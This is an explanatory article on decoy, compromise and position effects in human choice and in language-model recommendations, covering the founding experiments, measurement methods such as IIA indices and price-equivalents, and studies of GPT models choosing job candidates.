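# Decoy, compromise and position effects in language model recommendations

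## What decoy, compromise and position effects are

Decoy, compromise and position effects are changes in choice caused by the other options or their order, not by changes to the option itself. A decoy effect occurs when adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. A compromise effect occurs when adding an extreme option makes the option now in the middle more popular. A position effect occurs when the order of the options alone changes the choice. Marketing researchers established the first two in people during the 1980s. Researchers have since found versions of all three in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People now use these systems to pick products and compare job candidates.

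### One choice, changed three ways

A shopper is choosing between two six-packs of beer. The first costs $1.80 and has an average quality rating of 50 out of 100 from a blind taste test. The second costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70, so the shopper has to trade price against quality. These numbers come from *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982), which introduced the decoy effect. Suppose half of all shoppers choose each beer.

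Now the shop adds a third beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40. Hardly anyone should buy it, since the first beer costs the same and has a higher rating. The third beer is still cheaper than the $2.60 beer. The target is the option that the addition is expected to help, here the $1.80 beer rated 50. The competitor is the target's main rival, better on one attribute and worse on another, here the $2.60 beer. A decoy is an added option that is worse than the target on at least one attribute and better on none, but not worse than the competitor on every attribute. A decoy effect is a rise in the target's share of choices, either absolute or relative to the competitor, when the decoy joins the choice set (the options a chooser is shown together). Much of the literature calls this the attraction effect or the asymmetric dominance effect.

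Suppose the shop replaces the decoy with a beer that costs $3.40 and has a rating of 90, a reasonable choice for anyone who cares mostly about quality. The $2.60 beer, which was the more expensive of the original two, is now the middle option. If it gains share relative to the cheapest beer, that is a compromise effect. A position effect can occur with only the original two beers, when the shop prints them in the opposite order and some shoppers switch.

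| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1.80 | 50 | Target of the decoy |
| Second | $2.60 | 70 | Competitor; the middle option once the extreme beer arrives |
| Third | $1.80 | 40 | Decoy |
| Fourth | $3.40 | 90 | Extreme option |
| Fifth | $1.60 | 55 | Phantom decoy, sold out |

The last row shows a variant called a phantom decoy, which is better than the target but unavailable, like a sold-out beer that was both cheaper and tastier than the first one. People often choose the target more when a phantom decoy is present (Trueblood and Pettibone, 2015, *The Phantom Decoy Effect in Perceptual Decision Making*). *Testing alternative explanations of phantom decoy effects* (Pettibone and Wedell, 2007) treats this result as a puzzle for theories of choice. An ordinary decoy could work by making the target look good beside something worse, but that can't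 explain the effect of a phantom, which is better than the target.

### The rules that the effects break

Write P(x; A) for the probability that a chooser picks option x from choice set A, and let B be a larger set that contains everything in A. Regularity is the rule that adding an option cannot raise the choice probability of an option already there:

P(x; A) ≥ P(x; B)

Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, is the stricter rule that adding an option leaves the relative odds of the existing options unchanged:

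P(x; A) / P(y; A) = P(x; B) / P(y; B)

A chooser who obeys IIA also obeys regularity, though a chooser can obey regularity without obeying IIA. Under IIA, a new option leaves the odds between the existing options unchanged, so it must reduce their probabilities in equal proportion if it is ever chosen. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce built IIA into a model of choice in which each option has a fixed positive value v, and its probability of being chosen is v divided by the sum of the values in the set.

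In the earlier example, two beers each had 50% of shoppers. If a decoy is added and 2% buy it, IIA predicts 49% for each of the original beers. A result of 58% for the target and 40% for the competitor violates both regularity and IIA, because the target's share has risen and the ratio between the two beers has changed. If an extreme beer is added instead and wins 24%, while the middle beer gets 44% and the cheap one 32%, regularity holds because neither original beer has gained share. But the ratio of the middle beer's share to the cheap beer's has moved from 1:1 to 11:8, which violates IIA. An absolute gain from a decoy therefore violates both rules, while a purely relative gain, whether from a decoy or from compromise, violates only IIA.

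Ordinary competition can violate IIA, because a new product normally takes most of its sales from the products it resembles, which changes the relative odds of choosing the existing products. In the decoy effect, the new product instead helps the target, which is the product it resembles. Even regularity has sensible exceptions. Huber and colleagues repeat an example of a diner who always avoids the most expensive dish on the menu. If the restaurant adds a more expensive dish, the diner can choose the one that used to be the most expensive. Their own result was awkward for theories of choice because it seemed to occur without the chooser following any such rule.

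Regularity and IIA compare sets of options, and sets have no order. A position effect breaks a more basic assumption, symmetry. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) applies this assumption to machine-learning models that choose from sets, which should select the same options regardless of their order.

### The founding experiments

Huber and colleagues gave 153 business students choices in six product categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. Each option had two attributes. Different groups saw the decoy in different places, so the same product was the target for some students and the competitor for others. The researchers compared the product's share with and without the decoy. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. The target's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, and each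 rise violated regularity. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoys.

The gain varied widely by product, at 16 points for television sets and 2 for lotteries, and it also depended on the decoy's placement. Decoys that matched the target on its strong attribute and fell below it on its weak one, like the $1.80 beer rated 40, added about 13 points. Decoys that matched the target's quality but cost more, like a beer at $2.20 rated 50, added about 4, which was not statistically significant. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference within the same people was only 3 points, 56% against 53%. Huber and colleagues attributed the small difference to students repeating their earlier answers.

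Several mechanisms could produce this pattern, and the 1982 experiment could not distinguish between them. A decoy of very low quality widens the range of quality, so the gap between target and competitor may look smaller. But an even worse decoy did not produce a bigger effect, which counts against range as the full explanation. Alternatively, people may compare options in pairs and count each option's wins, in which case the decoy gives the target an easy win.

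Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure of their preferences pick the option they can best justify. An option is easier to justify if it dominates another or balances two extremes, and the second of these reasons led Simonson to predict the compromise effect before testing for it. In the main choice study, 372 students chose from sets of products such as calculators, apartments and mouthwashes. The calculators ranged from one with 8 functions and a 1% chance of needing repair within two years to one with 40 functions and a 9% chance, and each student saw three adjacent models from this range. The calculator with 16 functions took 48% of choices when it was the middle option and 26% when it was at the end. Across 11 such comparisons, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and nine of the differences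 were statistically significant.

Simonson was careful about what would count as a gain. An extreme option placed next to the middle one competes with it directly and takes some of its buyers, so the middle option's total share could go either way. The prediction was that it would gain on the other existing option. To take the competition out altogether, Simonson described some extreme options as unavailable. An apartment six miles away rose from 50% to 66% when the questionnaire also listed a closer, shabbier one that nobody could rent. (That apartment was not a phantom decoy, since it was not better than the target.)

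The results only partly supported the theory of reasons. Simonson told half the students that their classmates would evaluate their choices. This strengthened the decoy effect, as predicted, but barely changed the compromise effect, although a smaller pilot study had found a difference in both.

### How robust is the human decoy effect?

For three decades, most demonstrations kept the 1982 format of two or three products, each described by a pair of numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued that this format produced the decoy effect. They ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number, and found no decoy effect in any of them. In one study, people sampled cherry Kool-Aid, grape Kool-Aid and a half-strength grape. Adding the half-strength grape was meant to increase the share of people choosing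 the normal grape, but that share fell from 53% to 39%, a drop just short of conventional significance.

Frederick and colleagues' experiments that kept the options the same and changed only the presentation are more telling. People chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, with or without a decoy that was slightly worse than the risky one. When the chances of winning were printed as percentages, the decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When the same chances were drawn as shaded parts of a wheel, the share went from 24% to 26%. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reported 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 product classes. Eleven produced it reliably, fewer than expected given the studies' statistical power. Verbal descriptions and pictures again reduced the effect.

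Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same journal issue, in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014). They argued that they had designed the original experiment to test an assumption of rational choice theory, and that a violation is informative even if it occurs only under particular conditions. For instance, the chooser has to notice that one option dominates another and must not already have a firm preference. This is a fair defence of the science, but in making it they give up much of the claim that shops can expect decoys to work on ordinary customers.

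Later work has revised the limit that Frederick and colleagues placed on the decoy effect. In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) showed people photographs of olive oil bottles, where a bigger bottle cost more and the decoy was only partly full. There were no numbers to read, yet a partly full big bottle raised the share of the full big bottle from 42.5% to 69.9%. The effect reversed when the pictures differed in qualities such as colour. The decoy effect may therefore not require numerals, but it seems to help if people can perceive the attribute as an amount.

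Two large studies have tested for the effect in real purchases, with conflicting results. Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022), in *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*, ran a field experiment on a flight-search website. The site normally highlighted the cheapest and the fastest itinerary above its results. For some users it also highlighted a decoy, a third itinerary chosen so that one of the first two dominated it. Over 146,851 search sessions, about 17% of users in both groups clicked through to a seller at least once, and the highlighted itinerary that the decoy favoured did no better than its rival, at about 2% each. Splitting the sessions by device, price, number of results and other variables revealed one small effect, for trips more than four weeks away, which is roughly what chance would produce from that many tests.

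The randomisation makes this the stronger of the two designs, but the treatment was mild because everyone's results already included the decoy and the experiment only made it prominent. Rafai and colleagues also had to use existing flights, whereas researchers in a laboratory can invent the ideal decoy.

In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. They compared pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and one with better ratings. When one wine in a pair dominated the average of the other wines on sale, the balance between the two shifted by roughly 1%. The shift was much weaker among people who bought wine often. The study was observational, and the researchers had to infer what was on each shelf from what other customers bought in the same shop on the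 same day. A shift that small could have other causes, although the analysis controlled for several.

People reliably show the decoy effect when they compare a few options on clear numerical attributes, but the effect is small or absent in most shopping. This difference matters for language models because a product list given to a model as text, with a price and a star rating on each line, resembles the 1982 questionnaire much more than a supermarket shelf.

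### How a language model chooses

A choice set usually reaches a language model as part of a prompt: an instruction, a list of options with their attributes, and a question such as which one to buy. Software first cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

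p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called temperature. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

Suppose a model must reply with the letter A or B, and no other token has any real chance. If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the model answers A about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, A's share approaches 100%. A single model can therefore have choice shares, much as a crowd of shoppers does, and a researcher can estimate them by asking the same question many times. When the answer is a product name of several tokens, its probability is found by multiplying the probabilities of each token given the ones before it.

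The formula is Luce's model again, with exp(z / T) as the value of each token. If the scores stayed fixed, adding a third option could not change the odds between A and B, so IIA would hold. But the model computes the scores from the whole prompt, so adding a third beer to the list can change the scores for the first two, and so can reversing their order. Training may make a model nearly ignore such changes, but nothing in the calculation guarantees it. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. They compute the final scores partly from that reasoning, which a decoy or a change of order can also alter.

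## How the effects are measured in a language model

A researcher can repeat the 1982 decoy experiment on a single language model by prompting it many times instead of recruiting students. Each call costs little, so the researcher can test every order of the options repeatedly. The model's answers can be harder to interpret than students' questionnaire answers, because a model may give the same answer on every call, or choose the first option so often that the products hardly affect its choice.

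### The basic experiment

The researcher prepares a control set with only the target and the competitor, and a treatment set that adds the decoy and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model receives each set in every order, two for the pair and six for the three options, so that each option appears equally often in each position. Without this counterbalancing, a decoy at the top of the list would also move the target down a place, and the researcher could not tell which change affected the model's choice. The researcher starts a new conversation for each call so that the model cannot copy an earlier answer, as some of the students in 1982 seem to have done.

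The researcher then finds the probability of each answer. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the researcher can run the model and read the scores of the answer tokens directly, so one run per order gives exact probabilities. Many commercial models return only their answers, so the researcher has to send the same prompt repeatedly at a temperature above zero and count the answers, which adds sampling error. If the target's true share is 50%, the share in a sample of 100 answers will usually be within 10 points of that, which is too imprecise to reliably detect an effect like the 1982 average of 9.2 points. Detecting an effect of that size four times out of five would take roughly 450 answers per set.

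At a temperature of zero, a model nearly always gives its top-scoring answer, so a shift in the target's probability from 60% to 90% would not change the answers. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4. It asked each question once at temperature zero and used a regression to estimate how price and quality affected the choices.

Finally, the researcher averages each option's share over all the orders and compares the two sets. Details vary between experiments. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) uses newly written products so that models cannot recall them from training. Shopping-agent experiments such as *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) randomise the order of products on the page.

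### Absolute and relative shares

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model splits its choices evenly between the target and the competitor. After the researcher adds a decoy, the target gets 48%, the competitor 40% and the decoy 12%. The absolute measure is the target's share in the treatment set minus its share in the control set, here −2 percentage points. Neither original option has gained, so regularity holds. The relative measure considers only the choices that went to the original pair:

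48 / (48 + 40) = 54.5%

Under IIA, this figure would have stayed at 50%. The target gained about 4.5 points relative to the competitor, so IIA fails and there is a decoy effect. A researcher who published only the absolute measure would report that the decoy had slightly hurt the target.

The two measures nearly agree when hardly anyone picks the decoy, as in 1982. A decoy share of 12% suggests a problem, because a chooser who notices that the target is better has no reason to pick the decoy. The model may be choosing partly based on position.

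Going from two options to three also lengthens the list, which could affect the choice on its own. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, describe a design that avoids this problem. It uses two sets of three options. Both contain the same core pair, but the third option favours one member of the pair in one set and the other member in the other set. Each core option is therefore the target once and the competitor once. If t and c count the choices of target and competitor in each set, the relative choice share of the target is:

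RST = ½ × [ t₁ / (t₁ + c₁) + t₂ / (t₂ + c₂) ]

With no effect, the average of the target's shares in the two sets is 50%, even if the chooser strongly prefers one of the core options. Many studies instead add up the counts from both sets before dividing. Katsimpokis and colleagues give an example with 30 target and 20 competitor choices in one set, and 10 and 15 in the other. The separate shares are 60% and 40%, which average to 50%, but pooling gives 40 out of 75, or 53%, which falsely suggests a small effect. In their simulations, pooling could create false effects or hide real ones. The same problem can occur with language models, even when a researcher sends equal numbers of prompts for both sets. The model may pick one decoy more often than the other, or fail to give a usable answer more often in one set, so the total number of core choices differs between the sets.

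The cost of using two sets of three is that they cannot test regularity, which requires a smaller set for comparison.

### Separating position from preference

Position needs a similar correction. Suppose a model chooses a product 80% of the time when it comes first in a list of two, and 50% of the time when it comes second. The average, 65%, is how often the model would choose the product if a website shuffled the list, but it may understate how much the model prefers the product.

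Suppose the model takes the first option regardless of what it is on a fraction r of calls, and otherwise picks the product with probability p. Then:

r + (1 − r)p = 0.80

(1 − r)p = 0.50

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives r = 0.30, so p is 0.50 / 0.70, or about 71%. The 65% average is closer to an even split than p is because the calls on which the model ignores the products add equally to each product's share.

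This answer depends on how position works. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, assume instead that being first adds a fixed bonus to an option's score. They work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. If Δu is the log-odds of the first option against the second, and Δu′ is the same quantity after the two options swap places, the bonus cancels out of half the difference:

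Δz = ½ (Δu − Δu′)

In the illustration, the log-odds are ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 in one order and ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0 in the other. Half the difference is 0.69, which corresponds to a preference of 67%.

The gap between 67% and 71% is small, but the two assumptions lead to very different predictions when the products differ in quality. If the model ignores the products on 30% of calls, a terrible product is still chosen at least 30% of the time when it comes first. If being first only adds a fixed bonus, a strong enough preference for another product outweighs it.

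### Token scores as preferences

Buchanan and Foster used this correction in a broader test of whether a model's scores behave like stable preferences. They asked twelve models to choose between financial portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk), and to reply with a single letter. For seven models with published weights, they read the scores directly. For five commercial models, they mostly relied on 20 to 50 repeated answers per prompt. They ran the experiments in June 2026 on models that answered without written reasoning. Some were already old, such as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

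Their starting point is that the formula that turns scores into probabilities is also a random utility model, a standard tool in economics. In such a model each option has a fixed value plus a random shock, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total:

U(i) = u(i) + τ ε(i)

Here u(i) is the token's score, τ is the temperature and ε(i) is a random number from a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve. If ε(i) is drawn independently for each token, the probability that token i has the highest total is exactly the one the formula gives. Researchers can read the fixed values u(i) from a model with published weights, whereas economists studying people have to infer them from choices.

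The scores can still change with the prompt, so Buchanan and Foster tested their stability separately. Their reflexivity index comes from offering a model the same portfolio twice, labelled A and B:

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

The index is 1 for a model that splits its answers evenly and 0 for one that always gives the same letter. A split of 73% to 27% scores 0.54. Because the first portfolio was always labeled A, the index mixes position effects with label bias. However, Buchanan and Foster found similar results with random labels.

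Their IIA index compares the odds between portfolios a and b before and after a third portfolio, c, joins the set S:

D = ln[P(a; S) / P(b; S)] − ln[P(a; S + c) / P(b; S + c)]

I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

If the odds do not change, I equals 1. In the decoy illustration above, the odds went from 1:1 to 1.2:1, which gives an index of 0.91. An index of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. The added portfolio had a lower return and a higher risk than both a and b, so it did not favour either of them and was not a decoy. The test therefore measures failures of IIA in general.

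| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
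| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

The transitivity column gives the share of cases in which a model that preferred a to b and b to c also preferred a to c. All twelve models also gave the higher probability to any portfolio with a better return and lower risk.

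The IIA index uses the absolute size of D, so random error in the counts can only lower the index. If a model split its answers evenly and satisfied IIA perfectly, 50 answers per set would still give an average index of about 0.84. The scores of the Claude and GPT models are well below that, but uneven splits produce more error, so some of their shortfall is probably chance. The models with published weights do not have this problem. Buchanan and Foster say the reflexivity and IIA scores are strongly correlated and suggest a common cause, but the correlation across the twelve models in the table is only about 0.24.

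### Is it only the strength of a preference that shifts?

Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's order of preference is mostly stable while the strength of its preferences changes, so the failures affect its choices only when it is nearly indifferent between options. The high transitivity scores support the claim about order, but they are calculated from scores already corrected for position, a correction that a user who sees one list in one order doesn't get.

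A more direct test is to swap two portfolios and count how often a model still picks the same slot, which means that position decided the choice. Buchanan and Foster report this rate for the seven models with published weights. The models never repeated the slot in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. They repeated it 14% of the time when the portfolios traded return against risk, and 42% when the portfolios were equal in estimated value. Position therefore matters most when the preference is weak, as the conclusion implies. But most shopping and hiring decisions involve a trade-off between two attributes, and 14% is too high to treat as a rare exception. That rate also contradicts the paper's main text, which claims that position bias has no economic consequence because it appears only between identical portfolios.

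The same data show that the indices are a poor guide to how often choices change. Position decided only 4% of trade-offs for Gemma 4, which has the lowest possible reflexivity score, but 14% for Llama 3.1 (8B), which has the best score in the table. This is because Gemma 4 reacts about 38 times as strongly as Llama to a difference in value between portfolios. A tiny bias is enough to settle its choice between identical portfolios, but a modest difference in value outweighs that bias. Dividing the estimated position bias by the weight on expected return puts both models on one scale. Gemma 4's bias towards the second option is equivalent to roughly 0.4 percentage points of return, and Llama's bias towards the first is equivalent to about 5 points.

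The IIA index has the same weakness. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to hold the same risk preference at different strengths. The index fell from 0.95 in the copy with the weakest preference to 0.50 in the copy with a preference four times as strong.

Buchanan and Foster also asked four of the smaller models to explain their reasoning before answering. The bias towards the first option grew in three of them and reversed in the fourth, Qwen 3 (8B). The models' choices also became more sensitive to return, but even after allowing for this, the bias in the three was 1.6 to 3.2 times as large as without the explanations. The test was narrow, and Buchanan and Foster limit their main claims to single-token answers about portfolios.

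They report only the index for the added portfolio, not how often adding the portfolio changed the model's choice. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) report how often an added option changed the choice in a different task, in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The main task was to label customer messages by type of request, such as a particular type of banking query. Each test began with the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third.

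Jev gives slightly different probabilities when it receives the same input twice, so two calls will nearly always show some shift even if the added label does nothing. Rajput and colleagues therefore ran every set twice and subtracted the noise:

excess = (shift)² − ½ (n₁² + n₂²)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the differences between repeated runs of the smaller and larger set. The excess would average zero if the shift were only noise, but it did not. Typical shifts in the log-odds were between 0.20 and 0.52, or changes in the odds of roughly 22% to 68%. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, moved the odds between the other two. The shift was only 0.01 to 0.03 in a comparison model that scores each option separately, and 0.70 to 1.10 in a small Qwen model that reads the whole list in its prompt.

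Despite these shifts, adding a label other than a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice in only 5–6% of the banking messages. Among contested messages, where both original labels had at least 5% of the probability, the rate was 14–16%. Contested messages made up about a third of the total and accounted for most of the changes. This is good independent evidence that irrelevant options mostly change choices that were already close, although it comes from one model sorting text.

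Full rankings are less stable. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, asked models to rank the four answers to each exam question, then removed one and asked again. When they removed a wrong answer, GPT-4o's ranking of the rest scored about 80 out of 100 for similarity to the original. The differences could reflect near ties among the remaining wrong answers. Removing an answer can also move the others up the list, so the score may include a position effect.

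### Putting a price on an influence

If a model already chooses the target product 99% of the time, a decoy can barely raise that share, however much it strengthens the preference. Counting choices can therefore understate the decoy's effect. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, avoid this problem by raising the favoured product's price until the model chooses it only half the time.

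They paired products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one description, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%. Let S(g) be its share of choices when it costs g more than the other product, as a proportion of the base price. The price-equivalent of the sentence is the smallest premium at which the share falls to one half:

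PE = inf { g : S(g) ≤ ½ }

At each price, the favoured sentence appeared equally often on each product and in each position. Each test of a sentence had 1,152 trials, with 24 calls for each combination of six product pairs and eight prices. The main study had 113,472 trials on seven models, with headphones and coffee machines as the products.

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with the strong sales claim in every trial, and headphones with a pointless sentence about a printed serial number in 99% of trials. The choice shares barely distinguish the two sentences, but the price-equivalent was 12.9% for the sales claim and 2.0% for the serial number sentence. Across the headphone tests, six sentences won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

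The ceiling can even reverse the ranking of two wordings. A note that only a few were left in stock won 95% of choices but was worth just 1.6%. A description saying that nine out of ten buyers keep the product won only 72% against one saying that one in ten returns it, but was worth 22.3%. The 72% doesn't measure how firmly the model stuck to its choice when the wording worked.

In a simple model of choice, a price-equivalent is the effect of the added sentence divided by the language model's sensitivity to price, so a language model that reacts little to price will appear easy to influence. Amazon's Nova Micro still chose some of the favoured headphones when they cost more than twice as much, but it also reacted little to price when there was no added sentence. Comparing price-equivalents between language models is therefore risky without a separate test of price sensitivity.

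The percentages are also less certain than the number of trials suggests. GPT-4o's price-equivalent for the strong sales claim ranged from 10% to over 26% across the six pairs of headphones, and rewording the question moved the strongest results by up to about 8 points.

Buecheler and colleagues' method could be used to measure decoy effects, though they did not test decoys. A researcher could vary the target's price to find the point at which the model chooses it over the competitor half the time, then repeat the test with the decoy present, counting only choices of the target or the competitor. The difference between the two prices would be the value of the decoy. This would work even for a target that the model almost always chooses at its normal price.

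### The price of coming first

The same method can measure how much a product's position is worth in money. Across 14,976 trials, GPT-4o chose the first option 56.3% of the time, but this figure depends on how many close choices the experiment contains. It was about 65% when the added sentences had little effect on the choice. When two identical products had the same price, every model chose the first one nearly every time. Buecheler and colleagues measured the value of that advantage by raising the first product's price until its share of choices fell to half.

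| Model | Price of the first slot | Picks the dearer twin at +10% | Picks the dearer twin at +80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 3.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 35% | 21% |
| Nova Micro | at least 80% | 44% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | at least 80% | 50% | 42% |

The last two columns average over both positions and help show how position affects the choice. A model that took the first option regardless of what it was on 30% of calls would pick the more expensive of two identical products at least 15% of the time, whatever the price difference. GPT-4o almost never picked the more expensive product, so the first slot acts only as a tie-breaker, which a price difference of about 1% can override. GPT-4o mini still picked the more expensive product about a fifth of the time,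 whether it cost 30% or 80% more, which is consistent with taking the first option regardless on about 40% of calls. The correction that gave 71% in the earlier illustration would therefore suit GPT-4o mini but not GPT-4o.

Counterbalancing can completely hide a model's tendency to choose by position. If a model always takes the first option and each product comes first in half the trials, each product is chosen exactly 50% of the time, as it would be on average by a model that answered at random. Llama 3.1 (8B) chose the first option in about 97% of trials, and it chose most of the favoured products between 50% and 57% of the time. A researcher who looked only at these averages might conclude that the model was unaffected by sales claims. When Buecheler and colleagues showed a model equally priced products in a screenshot, it chose the first one in every trial, so they could not measure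 the influence of the product images.

Averaging can also obscure effects in models that do respond to the products. On GPT-4o, the low-stock message was worth 6.1% when the product came first and 0.9% when it came second. The combined figure was 1.6%, well below the 3.5% midpoint, because it was calculated from the averaged choice shares, not by averaging the two prices.

Publishing the results for each position separately exposes both problems. Researchers can also count how often the model picks the same option after the two options are swapped. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues did this with pairs of exam answers. A model that always takes the first option would score 0%, and one that answers at random would score about 50%. GPT-4o scored 67%, and the best of the five models, Qwen 1.5 (110B), scored 83%.

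## What a dominated option does to a model's choice

Adding a decoy, an option plainly worse than one already on the list, can make a language model more likely to choose the better of the two. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found this in choices between products that differed in price and quality, as part of a study of how instruction tuning changes a model's biases. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) ran the most detailed test in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between job candidates with and without a decoy, then gave the decoy every combination of qualifications on their scale. Both models date from 2023, and few researchers have repeated the classic decoy test on the models of 2026, so the evidence is strongest for models that developers have since replaced.

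### A third candidate for a nursing job

In one version of the task, the model plays a fair and experienced recruiter who has to hire a nurse. Clinical decision-making and patient care count equally. The target has 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and the competitor has 6 and 3, so the prompt favours neither. The decoy has 2 and 5 years, a year less than the target on both counts but two years more patient care than the competitor. The model has to reply with a single letter.

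Valkanova and Yordanov used the same numbers for welders, house cleaners and full-stack developers, with two types of experience suited to each job. For mechanical engineers and social psychologists, they replaced one type of experience with a degree. In these two jobs, the target had a PhD and 3 years of experience, the competitor had a bachelor's degree and 6 years, and the decoy had a master's degree and 2 years.

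They ran all six orders of the candidates. They read the probabilities of the answer letters directly from GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 version they used did not provide these, so they collected 100 answers per order at a temperature of 1, or 600 for each condition. They measured the effect as the target's share with the decoy minus its share without it.

With GPT-3.5, the decoy raised the target's probability in all six jobs. With GPT-4, it did so in every job except mechanical engineer, and each of the five rises was statistically significant. The average rise was larger with GPT-4. Valkanova and Yordanov plot the rises without printing the figures, but their 1% significance threshold implies a rough minimum. With 600 answers per condition, a share that starts near 50% has to rise by about 7 percentage points to pass that threshold, which is a little less than the average rise among the students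 in the 1982 study.

Some shares did not start near 50%, even though the two candidates mirrored each other. This may be because the prompt always listed the two qualifications in the same order. That order could favour one candidate, but it would do so both with and without the decoy.

GPT-4's choice depended heavily on the order of the candidates. It often gave the same answer almost every time for one order and a different answer for another. In one of the six orders for the nursing job, adding the decoy raised the target's share from nearly zero to nearly 100%. That change alone adds about 16 points to the average over six orders. The decoy may reverse the decision for one list and leave it unchanged for another, so the average is a poor guide to its effect on any single list.

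A model this sensitive to order might also be reacting to the length of the list rather than to the dominated option, and comparing its choices between two candidates with its choices among three cannot rule that out.

### Moving the decoy around

The second experiment largely removes the doubt. Valkanova and Yordanov kept the target and the competitor fixed and gave the third candidate every combination of 1 to 8 years in each type of experience, or of five degree levels and 1 to 8 years of experience. If the third candidate was better than one of the original two, the description said they had no valid work permit, which the job required, making them a phantom decoy.

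The table sorts the results by region, using the nursing job as the example. The candidates with 2 and 5 years and with 1 and 8 years come from the paper, and the others illustrate their regions.

| Third candidate | Example: years of clinical decision-making and patient care | Target's share |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the target but not the competitor | 2 and 5 | Rises |
| Worse than the competitor but not the target | 5 and 2 | Falls |
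| Worse than both | 2 and 2 | Changes little |
| Better than the target but not the competitor, no permit | 4 and 7 | Often rises, less consistently |
| More lopsided than the target, in the same direction | 1 and 8 | Rises, mainly in GPT-4 |
| More balanced than both | 4 and 5 | Falls markedly |

The target gains when the decoy is a worse version of it and loses when the decoy is a worse version of the competitor. Every row has three candidates, so a reaction to the longer list could not produce this reversal. Katsimpokis and colleagues recommend a design with two sets of three options, which relies on the same comparison.

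Which decoys had the strongest effect depended on how the prompt described the qualifications. When both qualifications were given in years, the strongest effect came from decoys that were worse than the target on both. In the 1982 experiment with students, by contrast, decoys that matched the target on its strong attribute worked well. The results were closer to the students' pattern when one qualification was a degree, because the strongest effects then came from decoys with the same degree as the target. Two candidates with the same degree differ in only one number, which may make it easier for a model to identify the better one.

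The decoy's placement also changes the result for the mechanical engineer. A decoy with a master's degree had no detectable effect on GPT-4's choices, but a decoy with a PhD, which the target also had, raised the target's share significantly. Valkanova and Yordanov found this placement after trying about 40 combinations, and a search that wide will produce some large differences by chance. The regular pattern across jobs and both models is better evidence than the result for any one combination.

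The effective region was small in GPT-3.5 and wider in GPT-4, so a broader range of inferior candidates could act as decoys on the more capable model. This suggests the effect was not just a failing of weak models, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The size of the effect also varied more in GPT-4.

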